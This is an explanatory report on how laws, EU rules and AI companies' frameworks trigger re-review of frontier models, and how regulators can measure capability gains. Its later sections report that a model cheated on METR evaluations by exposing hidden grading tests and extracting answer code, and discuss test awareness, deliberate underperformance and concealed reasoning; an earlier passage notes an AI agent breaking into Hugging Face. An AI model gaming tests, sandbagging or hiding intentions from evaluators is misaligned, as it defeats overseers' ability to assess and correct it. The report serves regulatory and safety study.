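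OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages. A staged release can serve as a kind of informal review, since testers and officials can raise problems while few people have the model. But the developer decides who is in each stage and how long it lasts, so the developer is still approving its own release.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Congress is considering a more formal system. In June 2026 Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft covered frontier models alongside subjects such as workforce training, and included independent verification organisations to check developers' safety work. In July the two introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US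 HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The bill would not require developers to get permission before releasing a model. It relies on publication, regular outside assessments and an emergency power to stop a model. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later training. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations at first and then adds two rounds of 1.5 × 10^25 each, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26, and the model becomes a frontier model during the second added round.

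The duties increase with the developer's size:

| Developer | Size over the past 36 months | Main extra duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly compliance audit, and summarise the risks of internal use every three months |
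| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Hire a licensed verification organisation for continuing assessment |

The verification organisation, which the bill calls an IVO, would need a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It would examine the developer's safety framework, management, monitoring and response to identified risks. The test is whether the developer's precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage.

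The IVO would report at least every six months, and could choose to report more often if the risks are serious or changing quickly. A developer might update its model the day after a report, when the next scheduled one could be almost six months away, so the bill allows two kinds of earlier review.

The Under Secretary can require an *ad hoc assessment* at any time to check an earlier finding, see whether the developer has made the recommended corrections, or monitor a significant change in risk. The bill gives a critical safety incident and a substantial modification as examples of when risk may have changed, but the Under Secretary does not have to show that either has happened. The bill also sets no limit on how often the Under Secretary can use this power. An assessment could take up a developer's time, but it would not itself change what the developer may sell, so this broad power threatens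 investment less than FERC's power to order a fishway.

The IVO itself must start an *out-of-cycle report* if it decides that new information, emergent capabilities or material changes to a model have undone its earlier work. Emergent capabilities are abilities that appear in a model without anyone having aimed for them. The earlier work is undone if:

- a previous finding that the developer's precautions were acceptable is no longer valid;
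- the corrections that the IVO recommended would no longer be enough; or
- something the developer told the government after an assessment is no longer accurate.

If the IVO reaches that conclusion on 1 March and everyone takes the maximum time, the IVO must send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer by 8 March. The developer must tell the IVO by 15 March what it will do, and the IVO must judge by 22 March whether that is adequate. The developer must send its response and the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary by 29 March. Users can keep using the model throughout, so it has the same interim status as an aircraft already in service. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

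The seven days start when the IVO reaches its conclusion, which may be long after the model changed. An IVO can get any information it reasonably needs from the developer on request, but the bill's verification section does not require the developer to announce each update, so an IVO that does not ask may learn of an important change from the news. The FAA had the same problem with MCAS. The Under Secretary could reduce the problem by using the regulations on assessments to require developers to notify IVOs of updates.

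Ordinary violations would cost up to $1 million for each day they continue. A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day, so the fine would be less than 2% of its revenue. Publicity would probably matter more than the fine, because the developer would have to publish a version of every regular assessment within 30 days. It could remove trade secrets, details that could help attackers and some other material. The bill does not require it to publish the out-of-cycle reports.

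### Would further training count as a substantial modification?

In the bill, a "substantial modification" is a significant change in how a developer *deploys* a model, if that change makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The examples are enabling a new capability for fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data), releasing model weights (the numbers that determine how a model responds) and adding a new feature. Anyone with the weights can run the model without the developer. In most rules for approved products, "substantial modification" would suggest a change to the product itself.

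Suppose a developer spends two months training its existing model to write better software, and the new version is also far better at breaking into computer networks. Its name, price, features and customers stay the same. Has the developer made a substantial modification?

The most natural answer is no. The developer offers the model to the same people in the same way, so only the model has changed. The reference to fine-tuning doesn't change this, because enabling fine-tuning means letting others train the model, not training it further oneself.

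There are arguments for the opposite reading. The bill's definition of a frontier model counts the computing used for "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification". (Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for good results.) The word "other" suggests that the drafters saw further training as a kind of substantial modification, although this does not fit their own definition of the term. A lawyer could also argue that a model's sudden ability to hack is a new feature, but a developer would answer that a feature is something it adds deliberately.

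A better argument is that a retrained model could count as new. Developers must publish a report before or when they deploy a frontier model that is new *or* substantially modified, and the bill does not define "new", so having different weights could be enough. But then even a small correction to a model's tone would require a report, and a developer could reasonably object that Congress would not have needed a separate rule for modifications.

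The Under Secretary would have 180 days after the bill became law to write criteria for which modifications are substantial. Because Congress would have expressly delegated this task, courts would probably give the criteria some weight, but they would still have to fit a definition about deployment. Amending the definition to include a significant change in a model's capabilities would be safer.

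Whether a change meets the definition matters most for developers below the top tier, because at a very large developer an IVO must report on emergent capabilities and material changes either way. If the company in the example has had revenue of $3 billion and spent $8 billion on AI over three years, it has no IVO. The public might then not hear about the new hacking ability until the next yearly audit, which only checks whether the company has followed its own framework.

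### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model if any of these presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order might cover the whole model or only some users, purposes or means of access. For example, a developer could have to stop selling public access while security researchers keep using the model.

The Secretary would normally begin with a provisional order, after giving the developer notice and a chance to correct the problem. If the risk is too urgent for that, the Secretary can issue the order first. Suppose the developer receives it on 1 March.

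1. The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing.
2. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary must decide by 10 April, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses on 15 April, after 45 days, unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order.
4. A final order issued that day lasts until 14 July, or 90 days. To renew it, the Secretary must make a new finding based on the facts at that time.

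A licence usually continues until the regulator justifies a change, as FERC must for a dam. These expiry dates would instead end a restriction on an AI model unless the Secretary justified it again every 90 days. This would protect developers from an order that continues only because no one reconsiders it. But it would also require the government to keep proving an imminent danger while the model is unavailable and nothing is going wrong.

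Unlike the reporting rules, the emergency power clearly covers further training. Unless an order says otherwise, it also applies to any model made by changing the original's weights, whether by fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, compression or merging with another model, and to later models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs. A developer therefore could not escape an order by retraining the model slightly and renaming it. If the retraining removed the danger, the developer could ask the Secretary to lift the order and would get an answer within 14 days.

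Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, about 18% of daily revenue for the developer earning $20 billion a year. Deliberate violations could lead to prison. The developer generally could not challenge a provisional order in court until a final order replaced it, except on constitutional grounds.

The section would also limit the government. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes it as the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A future export control directive based mainly on that risk would be unenforceable unless it followed the section's procedures. Officials could still use export controls for other reasons, such as keeping a technology from a foreign army, but those reasons may be hard to separate from catastrophic risk.

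### The November revision

Trahan published a new summary of the bill on 19 November 2026, after Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. The original bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in the areas it covers. The revision would displace weaker state rules but keep more protective ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

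*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. She has not released the full text, so nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether the six-month interval, the seven-day report or the definition of substantial modification will change.

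An audit of recursive self-improvement would examine how a developer makes its models, so it might catch rapid changes earlier than a review of each finished version would. Whether it works as a trigger for re-review will depend on the wording.

The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that the new majorities will press for rules on frontier models, but says the scope and timing of those rules are uncertain because government is divided.

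Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents, which companies would have to report within 15 days. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the bill might not have covered that breach, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. It covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems that a company offers to others, while the breach began in a test and involved an unreleased model.

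### The European Union

The EU's AI Act (2024) has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them. Under the system rules, the provider of a high-risk system, such as software that sorts job applicants or controls safety equipment, must carry out a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This assessment checks that the system meets the legal requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

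The Act also allows for systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. Changes that the provider specified in advance and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial. This resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plan. When a change does require a new assessment, the provider often carries it out itself, so there may be no outside review. The EU has postponed these duties, and they do not yet apply.

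Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models don't need a conformity assessment or any other permission to release them. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, meaning it could cause serious harm across the EU. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model and reduce its risks. The Commission can test the model itself and can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a dangerous model but cannot order a review.

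The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model as the same model when its developer continues to work on it, so further training does not create new notification duties. A different company that modifies the model generally becomes responsible as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that threshold is 10^25, so a company using 9 × 10^24 would fall below it even if its training gave the model a dangerous capability.

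The Code of Practice (2025) covers changes in capability more directly. It is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has refused. Before releasing a model, a signatory writes a report explaining why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold, which in effect makes the report a reopener clause written by the developer.

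It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think that the explanation has been materially undermined. The Code's examples include:

- a material change in what the model can do or tends to do, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power when it answers;
- a material change in how people use the model;
- a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one; and
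- progress in testing methods that casts doubt on the earlier evaluations.

If the developer makes the change, it must finish a full risk assessment and update the report before it releases the changed model. Otherwise, it must do so within a reasonable time. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, it is about to release a more capable model, or the model is at least as safe as others already assessed.

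The retrained model with the new hacking ability is a straightforward case under the Code. The table applies the tests to this change and several others.

| Change | "Substantial modification" in the FRONTIER Act? | Out-of-cycle report under the FRONTIER Act? | New model report under the EU Code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer releases the model's weights | Yes, if the release makes a risk assessment necessary | Yes, if it undoes an earlier finding | Yes, if it undermines the earlier explanation |
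| The developer trains the model further and it becomes much better at hacking | Probably not | Yes, if it undoes an earlier finding | Yes, before release |
| Researchers discover that an unchanged model can do more than its developer thought | No | Yes, if it undoes an earlier finding | Yes, within a reasonable time |
| The developer moves the model to faster computers and its behaviour stays the same | No | No | No |

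In the third row, the product has not changed, so the rules for aircraft and medical devices would not treat the case as a modification. An authority would have to use a separate power, such as the new-information rule for discharge permits. This may happen often with AI models, because users and researchers keep finding new ways to use a model after its release.

The Code still relies first on the developer to recognise when its own explanation no longer holds. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company earning €20 billion a year could be fined up to €600 million, which gives it a stronger reason to err on the side of updating the report than the daily penalties in the FRONTIER Act do.

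### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments.

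The law doesn't define a substantially modified version. It requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require disclosure. A developer can therefore choose a strict or lax test. If it chose "any update that performs 20% better on our hacking tests", an update that performed 15% better wouldn't need a new report.

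The state can penalise a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. This makes the developer's promises enforceable, but it can also discourage precise ones, because the attorney general can prove a breach of a numerical trigger more easily than a breach of a promise to use judgement. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it does not need anyone's consent.

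The state also learns of some changes through incident reports. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, notes that the federal drafters also proposed 15 days in their June draft but cut it to 72 hours in the July bill.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to follow California's law closely, including its requirement for reports on new and substantially modified models. The act gives developers 72 hours to report incidents and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations.

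The bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives would stop both states from imposing new obligations in these areas. Trahan's revision would keep the states' laws in force where they are stricter than the federal rules. California's undefined phrase could cover further training more easily than the federal definition, so developers would have to consider whether that makes California's rule stricter.

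### The companies' own triggers

Developers still approve most models themselves, so the re-testing conditions that apply most often are in their own safety frameworks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once had two numerical triggers. The 2024 and 2025 versions required a comprehensive assessment if a model's effective compute was at least four times that of the last fully assessed model, or if six months of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated since that assessment. Effective compute is the amount of computing used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the training method, so doubling both quadruples it.

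Because the baseline was the last fully assessed model, small increases counted cumulatively. Suppose Anthropic had released three models, each with 1.7 times the effective compute of the one before. Although each step was well below the fourfold limit, the models would have had 1.7, 2.9 and 4.9 times the effective compute of the last fully assessed model, so the third would have needed a full assessment. The NRC's rolling baseline for nuclear plants does not count small changes cumulatively.

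Version 3 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, replaced this system with risk reports every three to six months. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must explain how the model changes the latest report's analysis. A fixed date is harder to argue about than a measure of effective compute, and a single report on the company's models can consider how they interact. But Anthropic now has to judge what "significantly more capable" means instead of applying a numerical threshold.

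Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had to reassess a model if it changed the deployment conditions so much that the existing reports no longer reasonably applied. The framework's examples were enabling fine-tuning, releasing weights and adding significant new features, nearly the same list as in the FRONTIER Act's definition of substantial modification. A separate trigger covered incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability. The bill's definition has no equivalent of that trigger, which is the one that would cover the retrained model.

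The word "unexpectedly" creates a practical difficulty, because OpenAI can only discover an unexpected gain by testing an update that it expected to be minor. The framework therefore depends on cheap automatic tests run on every version, followed by more thorough tests if the results look unusual. These tests may not measure capability reliably.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework changed in a similar way to Anthropic's. Under the first version, in 2024, the company aimed to test models for every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Under the September 2025 version, it assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. It also assesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better, until it retires the model or releases a more capable one.

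In all three frameworks, the company decides whether a trigger has occurred, carries out the new assessment and decides whether the model can stay on sale. Nuclear operators also classify their own changes, but they use criteria set by the NRC, while AI developers write their own. Outside reviewers can see parts of a developer's work, and California can penalise a large developer for breaking its framework, but no authority has to agree that the framework is strict enough.

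The table lists the triggers that apply or that Congress has considered. Entries for the FRONTIER Act follow the July text.

| Rule | Trigger | Who invokes it | Deadline | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | A new model that meets a classified cyber threshold | The developer, voluntarily | Access for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Government testing, with no power to refuse release |
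| FRONTIER Act (bill), regular assessment | Passage of time | The IVO | At least every six months | Report with recommended corrections |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), ad hoc assessment | A need to check earlier findings, corrections or a significant change in risk | The Under Secretary | Any time | New assessment or report |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), out-of-cycle report | New information, emergent capabilities or material changes that undo earlier work | The IVO | Seven days after its conclusion | Report, then a response from the developer within seven days |
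| FRONTIER Act (bill), emergency order | Imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary of Commerce | Takes effect when the developer receives it | Suspension or restriction, including of modified models |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (not yet in force) | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new intended purpose | The provider | Before the modified system goes into use | New conformity assessment |
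| EU Code of Practice | Material doubt about the explanation of why risks are acceptable | The developer | Before release if the developer made the change, otherwise a reasonable time | Updated model report |
| California SB 53 | A new or substantially modified model | The developer | Before or at release | Public transparency report |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A new or substantially modified model | The developer | Before or at release | Public transparency report |
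| Anthropic, version 3 | Passage of time, or a significantly more capable model | Anthropic | Every three to six months, or at release | Risk report, or an explanation of what has changed |
| OpenAI, April 2025 version | Changed deployment conditions, or an unexpectedly large gain in capability | OpenAI | Before deployment | New internal assessment |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 version | Meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | Google DeepMind | No fixed period | Further risk assessment |

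## How can a regulator tell that an approved AI model has become more capable?

Most re-review triggers for AI models, other than fixed dates, depend on someone noticing that a model can do more than before. An increase in capability is harder to measure than a water company's turnover or the flow below a dam, because a model's performance depends on how people use it and the same test can give different results on different days.

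### Five ways a model can gain ability

*Further training by the developer* changes the model's weights. Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, as training continues, and may release a later one under the same name. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates frontier models for the British government, tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. The earlier one completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, and the later one in 6 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* concluded that a notable jump in capability can happen without a new model release.

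*Fine-tuning by others* also changes the weights, but only in the copy that the other company uses. If the developer has published the weights, it and the regulator might never see that copy. Some changes to the weights reduce ability, such as pruning (removing parts of a model) and quantisation (storing its weights less precisely). Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, add that giving a model new skills is much harder than removing old ones.

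*New tools and surrounding software* can make a model more capable without changing its weights. A model that can only write a program may produce one that fails, but the same model may finish the job if the software around it, known as a scaffold, lets it run the program, read the error message and try again. AISI uses a simple scaffold so that it can compare models over time, and accepts that this understates what they could do with a better one.

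*More computation per answer* doesn't change the weights either. Testers measure it in tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes. AISI reported that no model it tested could complete the network attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. The Decoder, a news site, reported from the same research that success on software tasks rose by about 25% when the budget went from one million tokens to ten million, and that about 8% of the cyber tasks needed more than ten million. A developer can therefore make an approved model more capable by letting it work for longer.

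*Discovery* reveals an ability that the model already had. After Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview to secure their software, the number of serious security flaws recorded by 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). But the project included up to $100 million of free use, and a start-up claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. Part of the rise may therefore have come from spending more on an ability that other models already had.

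A regulator that checked only whether the weights had changed would miss the last three of these, and would also review trivial updates.

### Training computation and elapsed time

The easiest measures to apply are proxies that tend to rise with capability, such as the amount of computation used in additional training. The developer knows this figure, and a regulator can set a threshold in advance, as the EU did for companies that modify another developer's model.

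The same amount of computation can produce very different results. Some fine-tuning methods adjust only a small set of added weights, which takes far less computation than adjusting all of the model's weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues found no way to link computation, cost or the amount of data to a change in behaviour without experiments. They propose that researchers apply one method at several strengths to several models and measure how much each model changes. A regulator could then set a threshold for that method, but only if computation, cost or the amount of data had predicted the changes well. Researchers would have to repeat the work for each common method. Even then, the measure would be zero when a developer added tools or raised the token budget.

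Some developers use computation only as a first screen. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among leading AI companies, says that models below a computation threshold may skip the full assessment unless they are specialised, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences.

Elapsed time is even simpler, and nobody can argue about the date. It works well if capability grows at a steady and known rate, but estimates of the rate have changed quickly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Over six months, capability on this measure grows by a factor of 1.7 at the first rate and 2.4 at the second. A regulator that chose a six-month interval based on the earlier estimate would have allowed much more growth between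 reviews than it intended.

Progress also comes in jumps. Epoch AI estimated that the version of Mythos Preview that partners received in April was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. These trends follow the best models available at each date, but a single model may not improve at all if nobody updates it, gives it new tools or studies it further. A fixed review interval can therefore be too long for one model and unnecessary for another.

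### Comparing the old version with the new

A regulator can instead test the model before and after a change. Pacchiardi and colleagues set out two ways to do this. One uses a capability profile, which gives the model a level in each of four broad cognitive domains according to how difficult a task it can handle. The distance between the two versions is the sum of the differences:

distance = |new₁ − old₁| + |new₂ − old₂| + |new₃ − old₃| + |new₄ − old₄|

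Suppose one update raises the model's level in the first domain by 0.4, and a later update raises its level in the second domain by 0.4. The distance from the original, summed across domains, is now 0.8, but a regulator that looked only at the largest single difference would still see 0.4. The sum treats losses like gains, so a model that became worse by 0.4 in two domains would also score 0.8. A regulator concerned with danger would do better to count only the gains.

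The broad profile can also hide a narrow change. If a model became much better at breaking into networks and at nothing else, its profile might barely change. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept this but still prefer profiles for general-purpose models because profiles predict performance across many tasks.

Their other method compares the two versions' answers question by question, using a measure that other researchers developed:

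similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose both versions answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. Two unrelated models with that score would choose the same option about 65% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 for shared right answers plus 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3 for shared wrong ones). If the old and new versions agree on 90% of the questions, their similarity is 0.71. If they agree on only 70%, their similarity is 0.13, so the update has changed the model a great deal even though its score is the same. The full version of the measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option.

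This method can show that a model has changed but not that it has improved. It can also miss an important gain, because a model's similarity to its earlier version would stay high if it answered every easy question exactly as before and did far better on the next level of difficulty.

Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold for either method, which they regard as a policy choice, and their study does not represent the Commission's position. They also doubt that developers will soon be able to predict how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model. A regulator that approved a series of updates in advance would therefore have to require a test of each new version, as the FDA does for medical software.

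To tell whether an approved model has become more capable, a regulator has to run the old and new versions on the same test, so the developer must keep the old version available. Scores from different tests can differ even when the model has not changed. In January 2026 the research non-profit METR published new estimates for models it had already measured, using a larger set of tasks, and attributed the differences from its earlier estimates mainly to the new tasks and random variation (METR, 2026). When OpenAI published results for an August update to GPT-5.6, it warned that scores from its earlier reports were generally not directly comparable.

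The test also needs to be hard enough that the old version scores well below the maximum. If the old version scores 98%, the new one can gain at most two points, however much better it is. Epoch AI found that this had misled people who compared Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, because scores on several of the tests they used were close to the maximum. Newer and harder tests showed a wide gap between the two models. AISI has the same problem with its own cyber tasks. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest ones on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens.

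The table shows which measures would detect each source of change.

| Source of change | Weights | Added training computation | Repeating the old tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training by the developer | Changed | Rises, but predicts the gain poorly | Detects it, if the tests cover the new ability |
| Fine-tuning by others | Changed in their copy | Rises, if they report it | Detects it only if someone tests their copy |
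| New tools or software | Unchanged | Zero | Detects it only if testers use the new tools |
| More computation per answer | Unchanged | Zero | Detects it only if testers raise the budget |
| Discovery of an existing ability | Unchanged | Zero | Misses it, because the old tests missed it before |

### What outside evaluators can see

Developers run most of these tests themselves, but they also let outsiders examine some models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of access:

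- *Black-box access* lets evaluators put questions to the model and read its answers, and sometimes its written reasoning. They can try only a tiny fraction of possible questions, so they may miss an ability that appears only after a particular kind of prompt.
- *Grey-box access* adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible word, and lets evaluators fine-tune the model on their own data. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary questions do not.
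- *White-box access* opens up the model's internal workings completely. It allows the most accurate assessment, but it also creates the greatest risk that someone will steal or reconstruct the model.

Deeper access can also reduce the number of tests. If a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time, an evaluator who sees only the answers may have to ask it a hundred times to get a rough estimate of that rate. An evaluator who can see the probabilities the model assigns to each answer needs to ask only once.

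Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access may be enough for a minor update, grey-box access for a significant jump and white-box access for a step change. Matching access to the size of the update makes sense for a planned release, but it does not help a regulator discover an unexpected gain in capability. To do that, a regulator would depend on routine tests that take few resources to run, as OpenAI's framework does.

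The evaluators may also be testing the wrong version. AISI published its first results for Mythos Preview in April 2026, but Epoch AI reports that the version the partners received that month was much stronger than the early checkpoint used in some public comparisons. Anyone who judged the released model by the early results would have underestimated it.

### Three runs in ten, then six in ten

The two AISI results show that a small test can prove little. AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the first checkpoint finished in 3 of 10 runs, with up to 100 million tokens a run. The newer checkpoint finished in 6 of 10, but the increase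 could be due to chance.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of such a result if nothing had changed. Nine of the twenty runs succeeded. Suppose that the two checkpoints were equally able, so that each successful run was as likely to belong to one as to the other. The number of ways to pick 9 runs out of 20 is 167,960. In 25,200 of them, 3 successes fall to the first checkpoint and 6 to the newer one:

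(120 × 210) ÷ 167,960 = 15.0%

Here 120 is the number of ways to choose 3 runs from 10, and 210 is the number of ways to choose 6 from 10. Adding the more lopsided splits of 2 and 7, 1 and 8, and 0 and 9 brings the probability to 18.5%. Doubling this to count equally large differences in the other direction gives a two-sided probability, or p-value, of 37%. Researchers usually want a p-value below 5% before they call a difference established.

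With ten runs of each checkpoint, the newer one would have needed 9 successes against the older one's 3 to pass that test. If AISI had run each checkpoint 30 times and seen the same success rates (9 and 18 successes), the p-value would have been 3.7%. AISI would need about 50 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise in the success rate from 30% to 60%.

A p-value of 37% does not show that the two checkpoints were equally capable, and other evidence suggests they were not. The first checkpoint could not complete AISI's other range, an attack on industrial equipment called "Cooling Tower", but the newer one completed it in 3 of 10 runs. If the first checkpoint also had ten attempts at Cooling Tower, a test that combines both ranges gives a p-value of about 7%. The April version also scored well above the early one on Epoch AI's index, which combines about fifteen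 cyber benchmarks.

Counting only complete attacks also discards information, because a run that stops at step 31 counts the same as one that stops at step 5. The first checkpoint completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and comparing average steps would probably detect a change in fewer runs.

A re-review trigger can miss a real improvement or fire when there has been none. If it required statistical proof of improvement, the ten-run results would not have set it off, although the model had probably improved. If it fired whenever the newer version completed at least three more runs in ten than the older one, it would fire by chance about 13% of the time if the true success rate had stayed at 45%.

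### A 24-hour trigger

METR measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete on their own. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. For example, a regulator might have to review a model again once its time horizon passes 24 hours.

An evaluation published in June by METR (2026) found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of GPT-5.6, than by any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In some tasks the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it treated the cheating attempts.

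| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Does a 24-hour trigger fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as a failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Leave the attempt out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count as a success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

How testers treat cheating can change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length, solving four honestly, failing three and cheating on three. If cheating counts as failure, it succeeds 40% of the time, so the tasks are too long for it. If testers leave out the attempts where it cheated, it succeeds in four of seven, or 57%, and if cheating counts as success, the figure is 70%. In both of these cases, the tasks are within its time horizon.

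All three ways of scoring attempts in which the model cheated have flaws. Counting them as failures may understate the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, though finding a way into a hidden test is also a skill, and it may be the relevant one for a regulator worried about hacking. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

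METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones. A regulator could make the same kind of judgement, but it would then not be applying a numerical trigger. To keep the trigger, the regulator has to state in advance how to score cheating and whether the estimate or one end of its range must pass 24 hours. Under METR's usual method, the estimate is below 24 hours but the top of the range is above it.

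Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January set would take a person eight hours or more. AISI has only six cyber tasks that long, and the longest would take 12 hours. A threshold should be in a range where the test has plenty of tasks, so testers have to keep adding harder ones as models improve.

### Models that behave differently under test

A before-and-after comparison assumes that the model makes the same effort both times. METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation. A model that can recognise a test may perform differently there than in ordinary use. Deliberate underperformance could hide a gain if it occurred in the later test, or create the appearance of one if it occurred only in the earlier test.

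The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers investigate unexpectedly low scores as well as high ones, since a low score may mean a faulty test or deliberate underperformance. Access to a model's written reasoning can help evaluators tell whether it could not do a task, refused it or held back. The reasoning is less useful if training has taught the model to hide its intentions in it.

METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour was so easy to see. It would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because training might only have made the model better at escaping detection. METR thinks a conventional test before release cannot settle this question, because answering it would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. Under the terms of METR's own access, OpenAI had the right to review and approve its report, and METR cautioned the public not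 to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### What repeated evaluation costs

The computing for a larger test can cost little compared with what the developer earns. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, showed that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, a summary of that work, put the average cost of a 50-million-token run at about $10 and the highest at $60. If the cost rises in proportion to the number of tokens, running each of two checkpoints 50 times at 100 million tokens would cost about $2,000.

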